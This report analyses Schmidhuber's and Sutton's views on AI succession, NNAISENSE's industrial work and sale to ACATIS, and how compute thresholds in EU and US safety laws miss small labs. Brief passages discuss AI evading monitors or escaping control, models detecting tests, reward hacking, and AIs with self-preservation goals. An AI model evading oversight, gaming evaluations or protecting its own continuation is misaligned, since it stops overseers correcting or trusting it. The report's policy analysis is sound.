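His explanation is less convincing than his prediction. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals without sharing an idea of what is good, and a pause requires only the same kind of agreement. Steve Wozniak, Susan Rice and Prince Harry, who presumably disagree about many other things, all signed the institute's later statement on superintelligence. The fear that a rival will cheat is a more serious obstacle. Schmidhuber treats it as a reason not to try, but it is a reason to work on ways of checking compliance, as governments have done with nuclear weapons.

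He was harsher a few months later on MLST, saying that some people who write letters about the dangers of AI "are just seeking attention". That may be true of some of them, though his own predictions of trillions of robot factories in the asteroid belt also get attention. The accusation fits Yoshua Bengio badly. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and said that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier. According to Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, an unexpected acceleration in AI had changed his mind.

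The critics have since become more alarmed. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Bengio's warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could put humanity at risk within ten years. Schmidhuber also expects AIs with their own goals, but he expects most of them to move away from humans. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI. Schmidhuber's objection about rival governments applies to this proposal as much as to the pause, and the proposal's supporters would have to show how the body could detect a country that cheated.

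Schmidhuber doesn't oppose every rule. When The Hindu asked about regulating AI, he predicted that lawmakers would make self-driving cars compulsory if they caused one death for every ten caused by human drivers. Comparing deaths is a sensible way to regulate cars, because accidents are common enough to count and no single crash is a catastrophe.

It wouldn't work for a danger that might occur only once. The pause letter's author wants something closer to drug approval, in which companies have to show that a system is safe before they release it. In Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, the interviewer objected that the dangerous system would already exist by then. The author replied that governments also control research on dangerous viruses inside the laboratory, and that if a virus escapes anyway, the rules need to be stricter. Someone who believes, as Schmidhuber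 does, that AI could improve itself very quickly has more reason than most people to want controls during development.

### What Sutton and Schmidhuber think people can influence

Schmidhuber's claim that there is no "we" is almost the same as Sutton's first premise, that humanity has no single point of view. Both men conclude that nobody will stop AI and tell people not to be afraid, but they differ over what is left for people to do.

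Sutton thinks people can influence the terms on which they live with AIs, mainly through institutions that reward cooperation. Schmidhuber says less about living together because he expects humans and AIs to end up far apart. He told MLST that AI "cannot be stopped but it can be channeled" in a way that is good for humankind. By this he seems to mean useful products, open-source software and a careful upbringing for AIs, all of which affect the next few decades. organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber’s* similarly separates a near future centred on humans from a long-term future that humans can't follow.

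Sutton's position is harder to carry out because it requires people and much more powerful AIs to keep cooperating indefinitely. Schmidhuber's requires people to get through the transition safely, after which their distance from the AIs is supposed to provide most of the protection. He doesn't regard his own part in this as entirely up to him. When Bloomberg Businessweek asked why he feels the need to bring AGI about, he called himself the result of an old "deterministic but competitive process" and said he couldn't help it.

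## NNAISENSE, from general AI to industrial contracts

Schmidhuber founded NNAISENSE in Lugano in September 2014 with four former IDSIA researchers: Faustino Gomez, Jan Koutník, Jonathan Masci and Bas Steunebrink. It was his main attempt to build a general AI inside a company. The name is pronounced like "nascence" and refers to the birth of a general-purpose AI based on neural networks. Gomez became chief executive and Schmidhuber president.

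NNAISENSE took on industrial contracts from the start as a route to AGI. Shi and Li (2017), in *How AI is changing how we do business*, report that Schmidhuber said the company would solve problems for industrial partners and its AI would learn a new skill from each job, building on old skills and learning faster and faster. Large companies made good partners because they had data nobody else had and difficult control problems that would show whether the AI was improving. Schmidhuber expected AGI eventually to "transcend humankind", and he told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2018 that "a small team like ours" would be enough to build it.

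### Money, staff and advisers

Alma Mundi Ventures, a Spanish venture capital firm, announced NNAISENSE's first large investment in January 2017. According to startupticker.ch, the firm put between $500,000 and $5 million into each company it backed, and Bloomberg Businessweek reported that it invested a few million dollars in NNAISENSE. A German technology group invested in December 2018, according to the timeline on startup.ch.

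NNAISENSE had 25 employees in 2018. A Spanish government database, startups.one.gob.es, lists its estimated revenue as $3.8 million a year from 2019 to 2021 and $3.0 million in 2022. If each employee cost about $150,000 a year, a staff of 25 would have used up almost all of the $3.8 million, leaving very little for research that no customer had ordered.

In 2017 Schmidhuber named three advisers: Sepp Hochreiter, who had invented LSTM with him; Marcus Hutter, who is known for a mathematical theory of general intelligence; and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, according to the latter's *Jaan Tallinn*. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter that Schmidhuber dismissed.

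Tallinn's role at NNAISENSE is unclear. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) explains that he generally invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" and steer them towards safety. By 2023 he thought this had failed. The article also reports that he sat on DeepMind's board, led Anthropic's $124 million first round, and argued for a safety researcher to join Anthropic's board. There is no comparable account of his work with NNAISENSE, and no public record that he invested in it or advised it on safety, so his name on a list of advisers is weak evidence that the company took safety seriously.

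### Teaching a model car to park

NNAISENSE's best-known early project was a model car that learned to park itself, which it built with Audi's electronics subsidiary. Gomez explained the method to Today's Motor Vehicles. It is called neuroevolution because it breeds neural networks roughly as farmers breed cattle:

1. Engineers collected data from the model car and trained a simulator to predict how the car would move.
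2. They created a population of neural networks, each of which could drive the simulated car.
3. Every network tried to park and received a score, called its fitness.
4. The best networks became parents, and the computer combined parts of them to make new networks.
5. The new generation tried to park, and the cycle repeated until a network could do the job.
6. The engineers copied that network to the real model car.

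Standard training calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. Neuroevolution needs only the score, and it can test every network in a generation at the same time on separate computers. But it needs a huge number of attempts. With 100 networks, 200 generations and 30 seconds per attempt (invented numbers), a single real car would have to park 20,000 times, which would take about a week without a break.

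Learning in a simulator is also risky, because evolution selects the networks that score best there, including any that exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicted that the car could stop instantly on a sharp turn, the winning network might brake too late in reality.

The transfer worked well enough for a public demonstration in December 2016, when the car parked itself on stage at the main neural-network conference, held in Barcelona. It steered, accelerated and braked using only its own cameras. According to the press release carried by startupticker.ch, the car could park smoothly from any starting position and was the first vehicle to learn parking by reinforcement learning. But the release gave no success rate, and parking on a stage is much easier than parking on a street with pedestrians.

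NNAISENSE's founders wanted an AI that never stopped learning new skills, but they delivered a fixed controller to Audi. Its network had finished learning before anyone put it in the car, so a carmaker could test it in the usual way.

### Steel, heat and shares

NNAISENSE trained networks for ArcelorMittal, the world's largest steelmaker, to find defects in photographs of steel as it left the mill. It also worked with Festo, a German automation company, on teaching a soft robotic hand to handle objects.

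NNAISENSE later built a system to find faults for EOS, which makes industrial 3D printers. These printers build metal parts in thin layers, and uneven heat can weaken the finished part. NNAISENSE trained a network on records of many printing jobs to predict the next layer's heat pattern. The system compared this prediction with the heat the printer measured, and a large difference suggested a defect. Gomez said a conventional physics simulator couldn't have done this, so the model had to learn from data.

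The company also developed ARC, a control system for industrial processes that learns step by step. Steunebrink, whose title was Director of Artificial General Intelligence, called it a move towards "applied AGI", according to the Greater Zurich Area, a Swiss business-promotion agency. That is a very loose use of the term, because a controller that adapts to several kinds of factory is more general than one that runs a single furnace but still can't do most of the intellectual tasks that people can.

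ACATIS, a fund manager in Frankfurt, became NNAISENSE's most important customer. The two companies founded a joint venture called Quantenstein, whose AI used companies' financial data to choose shares and decide how much of each to hold, without human involvement. Shi and Li report that the new fund aimed to beat an index of world shares by 3% a year. In tests on data going back to 2006, the system had beaten it by about 5%. The lower target was sensible, because developers can try many versions on old data and keep the one that happens to do best. NNAISENSE hoped that the profits would pay for its research.

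### What its researchers published

NNAISENSE could compete with much larger laboratories on a well-defined problem. A year after the parking demonstration, at the same conference, it won the Learning to Run contest to train a simulated human body to run through an obstacle course. It beat 441 other entrants with a speed of 4.6 metres per second, against 4.2 for a Chinese team. In August 2022 it released EvoTorch, a free software library for the kind of evolutionary search it had used to park the car.

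NNAISENSE's most original publication was probably *Bayesian Flow Networks*, a 2023 paper by Alex Graves, formerly of DeepMind, and three colleagues. It describes a new way to generate images, text and other data. To generate a picture, a Bayesian Flow Network takes probabilities for each part of it and makes them more definite in small steps, whereas most image generators learn to remove noise from the picture itself.

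Suppose the current estimate of a pixel's brightness is 0, and a noisy reading gives 0.8. Each has a precision, which is a number showing how much weight it deserves. Bayes' rule combines them:

new estimate = (old precision × old estimate + reading precision × reading) ÷ total precision

If both precisions are 1, the new estimate is 0.4 and its precision is 2. This update treats every pixel separately, so a neural network then uses all the estimates together to predict what the whole picture probably looks like. The readings come from a real picture during training and from the network's own predictions when the system generates a new one. Probabilities change smoothly even when the data are letters or words, so the same method works for text with few changes.

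None of this research was about alignment or the control of advanced AI. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave Steunebrink, one of the founders, a grant for research at IDSIA on how to keep a self-improving AI benevolent. There is no sign that NNAISENSE continued that work.

In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum counted NNAISENSE among 72 active AGI projects. They put projects that only talked about AGI on a separate list, so they evidently thought NNAISENSE was doing some real work on it. Most of the 72 projects were not active on safety.

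### The sale to ACATIS

ACATIS (2025) announced on 2 October that it had bought all of NNAISENSE. The laboratory would stay in Lugano with Gomez as chief executive. Its job is to develop a "Large Investing Model" exclusively for ACATIS, which managed about €10 billion that summer. The model generates possible futures for many markets at once and uses technology from Graves and NNAISENSE that is almost certainly Bayesian Flow Networks.

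At the time of the sale, NNAISENSE planned to use the model in a market-neutral fund, which bets on some shares and against others so that market-wide movements roughly cancel out. The announcement doesn't mention steel, glass or 3D printing. NNAISENSE was founded to build an AI that could learn any task, but it now works mainly on a single task for its sole owner.

Schmidhuber had probably stepped down as president well before then. He still held the post in January 2017, according to the press release on startupticker.ch. BigMarker's *Welcome Note*, a page for one of the company's online events, lists him only as co-founder and chief scientist, and the file name of his photograph appears to contain a time stamp from February 2022. The Org's *NNAISENSE*, an undated staff chart, lists him as chief scientist and "former President". He most likely stepped down between 2017 and early 2022. Neither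 he nor the company seems to have given a public reason. His move to Saudi Arabia in 2021 would be an obvious explanation, but that is a guess.

Even less is known about his later venture, juergen.AI. The European Commission calls him its founder but doesn't describe what it does, and it has no widely reported products, staff or funding. It could be anything from a new AGI company to a business for his consulting work, so it isn't yet evidence of how he would run a laboratory.

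### Reliable products and controllable AI

NNAISENSE's customers wanted systems that worked, and some of its products detect faults. This is a form of safety, but another kind matters more if a company builds AGI.

| Marker | Reliability of its products | Control of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | None known | None known |
| Safety staff or research | Fault detection for steel and 3D printing | None known at the company |
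| Outside testing | Industrial customers could check results against their own products | None known |
| Public commitments | None known | None known |
| Leaders' statements | Gomez stressed quality, efficiency and lower costs | Schmidhuber expected AGI to transcend humankind |

In a made-up example, a printer makes 10,000 parts, 100 of them faulty. A detector that catches 95% of the faulty parts and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones would flag 95 faulty parts and 198 good ones. The manufacturer could inspect all 293 by hand. Five faulty parts would get through, and if one broke, the manufacturer could trace the cause and improve the detector.

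Judging a system by its success rate, like counting deaths from self-driving cars, works only where failures are frequent and no single failure is catastrophic. It also helps that everyone agrees on what a faulty part is, and that a metal part can't deliberately evade detection, whereas an AI that can plan might. A 95% success rate that satisfies a factory would be a poor result against an AI trying to escape control.

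Some of the methods could still be useful. Developers could train a model to predict an agent's normal actions and raise an alarm when the agent did something unexpected, much as the EOS system does with heat. This might catch a sudden change in behaviour, but it would miss an agent that had behaved badly from the beginning, since the model would have learned that behaviour as normal.

Quantenstein is an example of how much the two kinds of safety can differ. Although it traded without human approval, its owners could still sell the shares and switch it off, and the most it could lose was the fund's money. ACATIS also has a managing director responsible for risk management and compliance. These precautions are reasonable for a share-picking program, but they give almost no indication of how either company would handle an AI that could act outside the fund.

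### Why an AGI company became a contractor

NNAISENSE changed its description of itself within a few years. An early version, in datacareer.ch's *NNAISENSE*, gives the company's "ultimate goal" as marketing general-purpose AIs. A later one on startup.ch says that it was formed in 2014 to build neural networks for industrial inspection, modelling and control. The first mentions three years of partnerships and the second five, so the company probably changed its stated founding purpose between about 2017 and 2019. Steunebrink's title and his talk of "applied AGI" suggest that the company still aimed at general AI after that change.

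The original plan depended on each contract making a single AI more capable. But a steelmaker pays for a system that finds defects in steel, and gains nothing if the same system can also park a car. Customers' data are also often confidential, which makes it harder to reuse what a network has learned. Schmidhuber told Bloomberg Businessweek about a medical technology that the company might never disclose. NNAISENSE's engineers could carry ideas from one job to the next, but the company never publicly showed an AI that had accumulated skills across its contracts.

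A shortage of money made this problem worse. NNAISENSE had annual revenue of perhaps $4 million, so its founders couldn't afford to turn customers away for several years while they worked on a general learner. Frontier laboratories spent far more on general models and sold access to them afterwards, but NNAISENSE had to make sales first, and its customers wanted specialised tools.

NNAISENSE's industrial work fits Schmidhuber's beliefs, but a founder who dreaded AI succession could have taken the same contracts, because manufacturers had hard problems and money to spend. Schmidhuber forecasts factories that copy themselves, and the company worked on steel, robots and machines that print metal parts. He also told Bloomberg Businessweek that the real money would come from "machines building machines". But Gomez, who ran the company, gave its industrial customers ordinary commercial reasons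 for the work.

Schmidhuber's beliefs explain NNAISENSE's founding aim much better than they explain what it went on to do. They may also help explain why it published nothing about controlling the AGI it hoped to build, but the company was also small, and most AGI projects of the time did no more on safety. It did not race towards self-improving machines, as its president's forecast would have suggested, or work on safety, as Tallinn's association with it would have suggested.

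## Which safety laws and commitments reach companies this small

Keen, Oak Lab and NNAISENSE have published almost nothing about how they would control an advanced AI, and the main AI safety laws almost certainly don't require them to. The safety rules in those laws apply to models trained with a very large amount of computation, starting at 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) in the European Union and 10^26 in three American states.

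### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider has to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, none of which concerns whether the model is dangerous.

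The EU AI Act's safety duties start at 10^25 training operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The provider then has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue to the Commission that its model poses no such risk despite its size.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it matches the most advanced models in capability or impact. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions the number of users and access to tools as possible grounds. The official list of criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, starts with the number of parameters, so Oak Lab's trillion-parameter agent would stand out even if it took little compute to train. But a developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone, so officials would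 need to hear about the agent some other way.

The definition of a general-purpose model in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. A laboratory could run a very capable agent in-house for years without the rules for general-purpose models applying, as long as it didn't use the agent to provide a service to customers. Being based in Canada or Switzerland would not exempt a laboratory once it sold in the EU.

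The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. The changes do not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says they do simplify paperwork for small and mid-sized companies.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later reinforcement learning by the developer, and add heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

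| State | Any developer above 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Treatment of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish basic facts about each model it releases; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | No exemption for universities |
| New York | The same, but report within 72 hours | The same, and register with the state | Exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state |
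| Illinois | The same, but report within 72 hours | The same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Sharing a model mainly for research doesn't count as releasing it |

The "basic facts" listed in the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) are the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A founder with no interest in safety could write this report quickly. The developer also must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

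So even if Oak Lab trained at frontier scale, these laws would not require it to test its agents for danger until its revenue passed $500 million. It would also face little risk of fines in New York, because the state legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties only for large developers, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

NNAISENSE is far below the revenue limit, since its revenue was perhaps $4 million a year before its sale. The laws also count the revenue of a company's owner, and ACATIS now owns NNAISENSE. ACATIS manages about €10 billion, but most of that belongs to its clients. If it charged an annual fee of 1% on the money it manages, its revenue would be about €100 million.

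Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's AI safety law reached smaller companies and could have covered capable models that are cheap to train. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns by raising the revenue limit from $100 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits and excluding models below the computation threshold. New York's original bill covered "distilled" models, small ones that learn to imitate a larger one, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version leaves them out.

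The state laws might not cover Oak Lab for another reason, which is that they apply only to models "trained on a broad data set", and an OaK agent would learn from its own experience as it happened. A court might treat a robot's experience as a data set, but the drafters evidently had language models in mind. The EU definition would fit an OaK agent better because it mentions large amounts of data only as an example.

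### Canada

Canadian law matters more to Oak Lab, which is based in Canada. The government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems according to how people used them, regardless of how much computation it took to train them. A similar bill could cover Oak Lab's first product, while the foreign laws would probably still not cover it. Canada has also had a voluntary code for generative AI since 2023.

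### How far below the line Oak Lab would be

By Sutton's reckoning, Oak Lab's trillion-parameter agent should need about 2,000 watts on today's computers. Suppose it learned without a break for a year.

1. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 uses about 700 watts, so 2,000 watts would power roughly three of them.
2. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, which makes 3 × 10^15 for all three.
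3. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is about 9.5 × 10^22 operations.

This is about a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousandth of the American threshold. At that rate the agent would need more than a century to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

The estimate assumes that the chips always run at full speed, that cooling uses no power and that the agent uses standard 16-bit arithmetic. Real training often achieves less than half of a chip's top speed, which would lower the total to about 4 × 10^22. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the original estimate to 1.9 × 10^23, above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Oak Lab might then have to publish a summary of its training content, even for a robot that had learned by moving around a kitchen, but it still wouldn't have to test the robot for danger.

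Sutton expects digital agents to pool what they learn, which could change the result. If Oak Lab ran 110 of these machines for a year and merged their knowledge into one model, the total would be just over 10^25.

The laws are less clear about learning that happens after a sale. The American laws count later training that "the developer applies", which may not include what an agent learns in a customer's warehouse. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. An agent that had trained for a year and kept using computation at the same rate would pass that threshold after four months with its new owner. If the warehouse company then sold copies, it could take on some of the legal duties without ever having intended to train a model.

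### Why lawmakers count operations

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. A test based on computation does well on all three, since a company has to plan a large training run and usually has to rent or buy the chips.

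Computation is also a rough measure of spending. If a chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Keen's entire $20 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the EU's threshold and a seventh of California's. The American test therefore identifies rich companies without requiring anyone to judge what a model can do.

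A much more efficient way of learning would make computation a poor measure of a model's ability. If Oak Lab found a method that needed 1,000 times less computation for the same result, it could use 10^23 operations to match a model trained with 10^26. That is about a year's work for the 2,000-watt machine. The new model would be as capable as the ones legislators were worried about, but no safety duty based on computation would apply to it.

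The fixed compute threshold is also becoming less selective. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier. Lowering the threshold to cover efficient laboratories would make it even less selective, because 10^23 operations is typical for a language model with only a billion parameters.

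In defence of the laws, a thousandfold gain is speculative, and Oak Lab probably couldn't keep the method to itself for long. A frontier laboratory that used it with 1,000 times as much computation would probably build something stronger, which the laws would cover. That is reassuring if the main danger comes from the most capable model, but not if an agent becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, because a company far behind the leaders could reach that level too.

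### Testing abilities or counting money instead

One alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. The EU can already designate models on this basis, as a backup. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to include.

A limit based on a model's abilities is the only approach that would reliably reach a small laboratory with a very efficient method, but it has practical problems. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained, so a company can't easily plan around a rule that might apply only afterwards. Capable models sometimes detect that they are being tested. An agent that keeps learning could also exceed the limit months after its test.

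Another proposal would regulate companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. A company's budget changes more slowly than its models, and the rules could cover everything it does, including work it never releases. But if Oak Lab's founders are right that intelligence can be built cheaply, a spending test would exempt the company even if it succeeded.

Lawmakers might do better to keep the computation threshold for the full set of duties and also require a short, standard test of the agent's abilities from any company that sells a general-purpose agent. If one engineer could finish the test in a week, even a five-person lab could manage it.

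### Voluntary schemes and safety ratings

Voluntary schemes can't bind a founder who declines to join. They could still put some pressure on a company if its investors or customers expected it to take part.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 to share safety research. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, which rules out all three companies at their present size.

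At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks within limits they had set. Neither Keen nor NNAISENSE was among them, and neither was among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice in August 2025, though some very small companies were, such as the French start-up Pleias. Oak Lab didn't exist yet, and it is unclear whether any of the three has joined a scheme since.

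The EU code is the most practical of these schemes because signing it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission expects providers that haven't signed to report how they intend to comply. But the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so a small company could sign the rest without promising anything about dangerous abilities.

Published ratings concentrate on large developers too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded seven companies in July 2025 and gave Anthropic the best mark, a C+. It did not include Keen or NNAISENSE. That is a sensible use of the raters' time, but it means a small laboratory isn't credited for being careful or embarrassed for being careless.

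Small companies can make serious commitments voluntarily. Magic, a coding start-up with about two dozen employees, published a policy in July 2024 that promised full tests for dangerous abilities once its models scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark. Such a policy requires almost no work until the company's models pass the threshold. Magic had thousands of chips, though, and was much closer to the frontier than Keen or Oak Lab.

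### The case for leaving small laboratories alone

The best reason to exempt these companies is that their systems can't yet do much harm. Keen's robot plays Atari, and NNAISENSE's model forecasts markets. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. If a full safety programme needs one specialist at $200,000 a year, that salary is 10% of the $2 million a year that Keen planned to spend, but a negligible share of OpenAI's spending. Heavy rules could leave AI research to the few companies that can afford lawyers, and the field would lose people who are trying something different. The loss could include some safety research, since small, cheap agents are good for studying how reward hacking begins.

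These arguments are strong against applying the large-company rules to Oak Lab today, but weaker against asking it for anything at all. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. For Oak Lab, that could be as little as a page on what would make it stop. SB 53 doesn't require even that. It encourages reports of critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold, but only from developers that have also trained, or started to train, a model above it.

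California's legislators also based the exemption on current conditions. In the same law, they accepted that smaller companies' models may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that the state may then need new legislation. Passing it could take a year or more, which may be too slow if Carmack is right that AGI needs only a few more ideas.

### Rules that apply at any size

Ordinary law already covers these companies, however small. If a household robot injured someone because of careless design, the victim could sue its maker. But the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against very large harms. A company with $20 million that caused $1 billion of damage could pay at most 2% of it, so its owners would have too little reason to prevent the damage.

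The EU's rules on high-risk uses come closer to forcing a reluctant founder to take safety measures. They apply according to what a system is used for, so a program that screens job applicants is high-risk even if someone trained it on a laptop. Its provider has to manage the risks and design it so that people can oversee and stop it, whatever the provider thinks about human control of AI. The July 2026 amendments gave companies more time to prepare for these duties.

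The high-risk rules also let the provider of a system that keeps learning specify in advance how the system may change after sale. Changes within those limits don't require a new assessment. Specifying them is manageable for a program that adjusts a few settings, but would be much harder for an OaK agent, which is supposed to invent subtasks that its designers could not have listed.

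## How much influence these researchers and companies have

Sutton and Schmidhuber have had far more influence through their ideas, the people they train and their public statements than through their companies. Lawmakers use money and computing power to decide which AI companies matter, and the two men hardly count by that measure. Most of their influence comes from their methods. An engineer can use reinforcement learning or LSTM every day without thinking that AI should succeed humanity, so the spread of these methods isn't evidence that the men's views have spread.

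### The gap in money

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion in a single round, 1,500 times what Keen raised in 2022. Ineffable Intelligence, the London company that Sutton's former student David Silver runs, has raised more than Keen did in that year but less than Anthropic did in that round.

| Company | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $30 billion in one round, February 2026 | Thousands |
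| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Silver and six other "cofounders", September 2026 |
| Keen Technologies | $20 million, August 2022 | Six researchers in 2025, two of whom have left |
| Oak Lab | No funding widely reported by early December 2026 | Two founders, who plan to hire slowly |
| NNAISENSE | Revenue of about $3 million in 2022 | 25 employees in 2018 |

A small company can afford to test an idea on a simulated ant or an Atari game, but not to train a frontier model from scratch, which Javed says his and Sutton's algorithms would require. Oak Lab will therefore probably influence the most capable models only if larger companies copy its methods or invest in them, which they could do without sharing Sutton's other views.

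### Reinforcement learning inside language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text. This is close to supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to turn the model into a useful product.

In the version that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that this second network scores highly. Since about 2024, laboratories have also relied heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25. A simple training rule gives each attempt:

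credit = reward − average reward

The correct attempts get a credit of +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Training makes the choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Sutton contributed to this directly. Ronald Williams published the basic method in 1992, and Sutton and three colleagues developed a more general theory of it in 1999. Current language models draw heavily on his field, but less on his own research programme. The simple version above doesn't need temporal-difference learning, the method he is best known for, because it compares whole attempts instead of correcting one prediction with the next. Laboratories also stop the process before they release the model, which is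 the practice he objects to most.

### Who follows "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's 2019 essay reviews 70 years of AI research. He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made quick progress by building their own understanding of the problem into their systems, but that general methods of search and learning that used more computing power later outperformed those systems. The essay doesn't mention succession.

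People who favour training ever larger language models often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support. The essay gave their strategy a history and a memorable name, but it probably wasn't why they adopted it. OpenAI had released GPT-2, an early success of this approach, a month before the essay appeared.

Sutton doesn't think language models are a good example of his lesson. He told Patel that they use a huge amount of computation but also depend on human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He was still making this argument in July 2026. Hu reports that Sutton told his Shanghai audience that even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics are just contents of this particular world, and that an agent should discover them for itself.

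Investors have adopted the idea too. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), by the venture capital firm Lightspeed, explains the firm's investment in Ineffable partly by Silver's record of "steadily removing human priors from AI systems", which is very close to the argument of "The Bitter Lesson". Supporters and critics of language models can thus both claim to follow the essay, which has an unusually wide reach but does not settle the main strategic dispute in AI.

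### LSTM before and after transformers

Schmidhuber's most influential contribution is easier to trace through products. At each step, an LSTM network updates its memory roughly like this:

new memory = keep × old memory + write × new information

The network calculates "keep" and "write", which are numbers between 0 and 1. If "keep" stays at 0.99 for 100 steps, 37% of the original memory survives. In a simpler network whose signal shrinks by 10% at each step, only about 0.003% would survive. LSTM could therefore connect a word to something much earlier in the sentence.

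Google used LSTM for speech recognition on Android phones and, from 2016, for Google Translate. DeepMind later used an LSTM in AlphaStar, its program for playing the computer game StarCraft II. But Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and it soon replaced LSTM in most work with language. An LSTM has to read a document one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words at once during training, which suits modern chips. "The Bitter Lesson" would have predicted that LSTM would lose to a method that made better use of computing power.

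According to the European Commission's biography, Schmidhuber's AI "is on over 3 billion smartphones". That was probably more accurate before transformers took over than it is in 2026. The biography also credits him with introducing the principles behind transformers and two other important techniques in 1990 and 1991. Some of the researchers who developed the later versions dispute such claims. Even where he was first, that doesn't establish influence, because later researchers may have found the same idea without reading his work. His group's Highway Network, which appeared in May 2015, is a clearer case of influence. The Microsoft team behind ResNet, a very widely used design for image recognition, discussed it in their paper that December.

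### What their students and colleagues believe

Shane Legg earned his doctorate at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory, and later co-founded DeepMind. David Ha wrote a well-known paper with Schmidhuber in 2018 and later co-founded Sakana AI, whose researchers helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine. Sutton's most prominent former student is Silver, who led the reinforcement learning team at DeepMind.

Several people close to these methods have signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They include Legg, Silver, Andrew Barto (Sutton's former supervisor and co-author), and John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, the algorithm used for much of the early training on human feedback.

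Barto's signature is especially significant because he is as well placed as anyone to know what Sutton's methods imply. The list can't show how common Sutton's attitude is, since researchers who share it would have had little reason to sign. But it does show that people can help invent reinforcement learning, or take it into the largest laboratories, and still worry about extinction.

### Ineffable Intelligence

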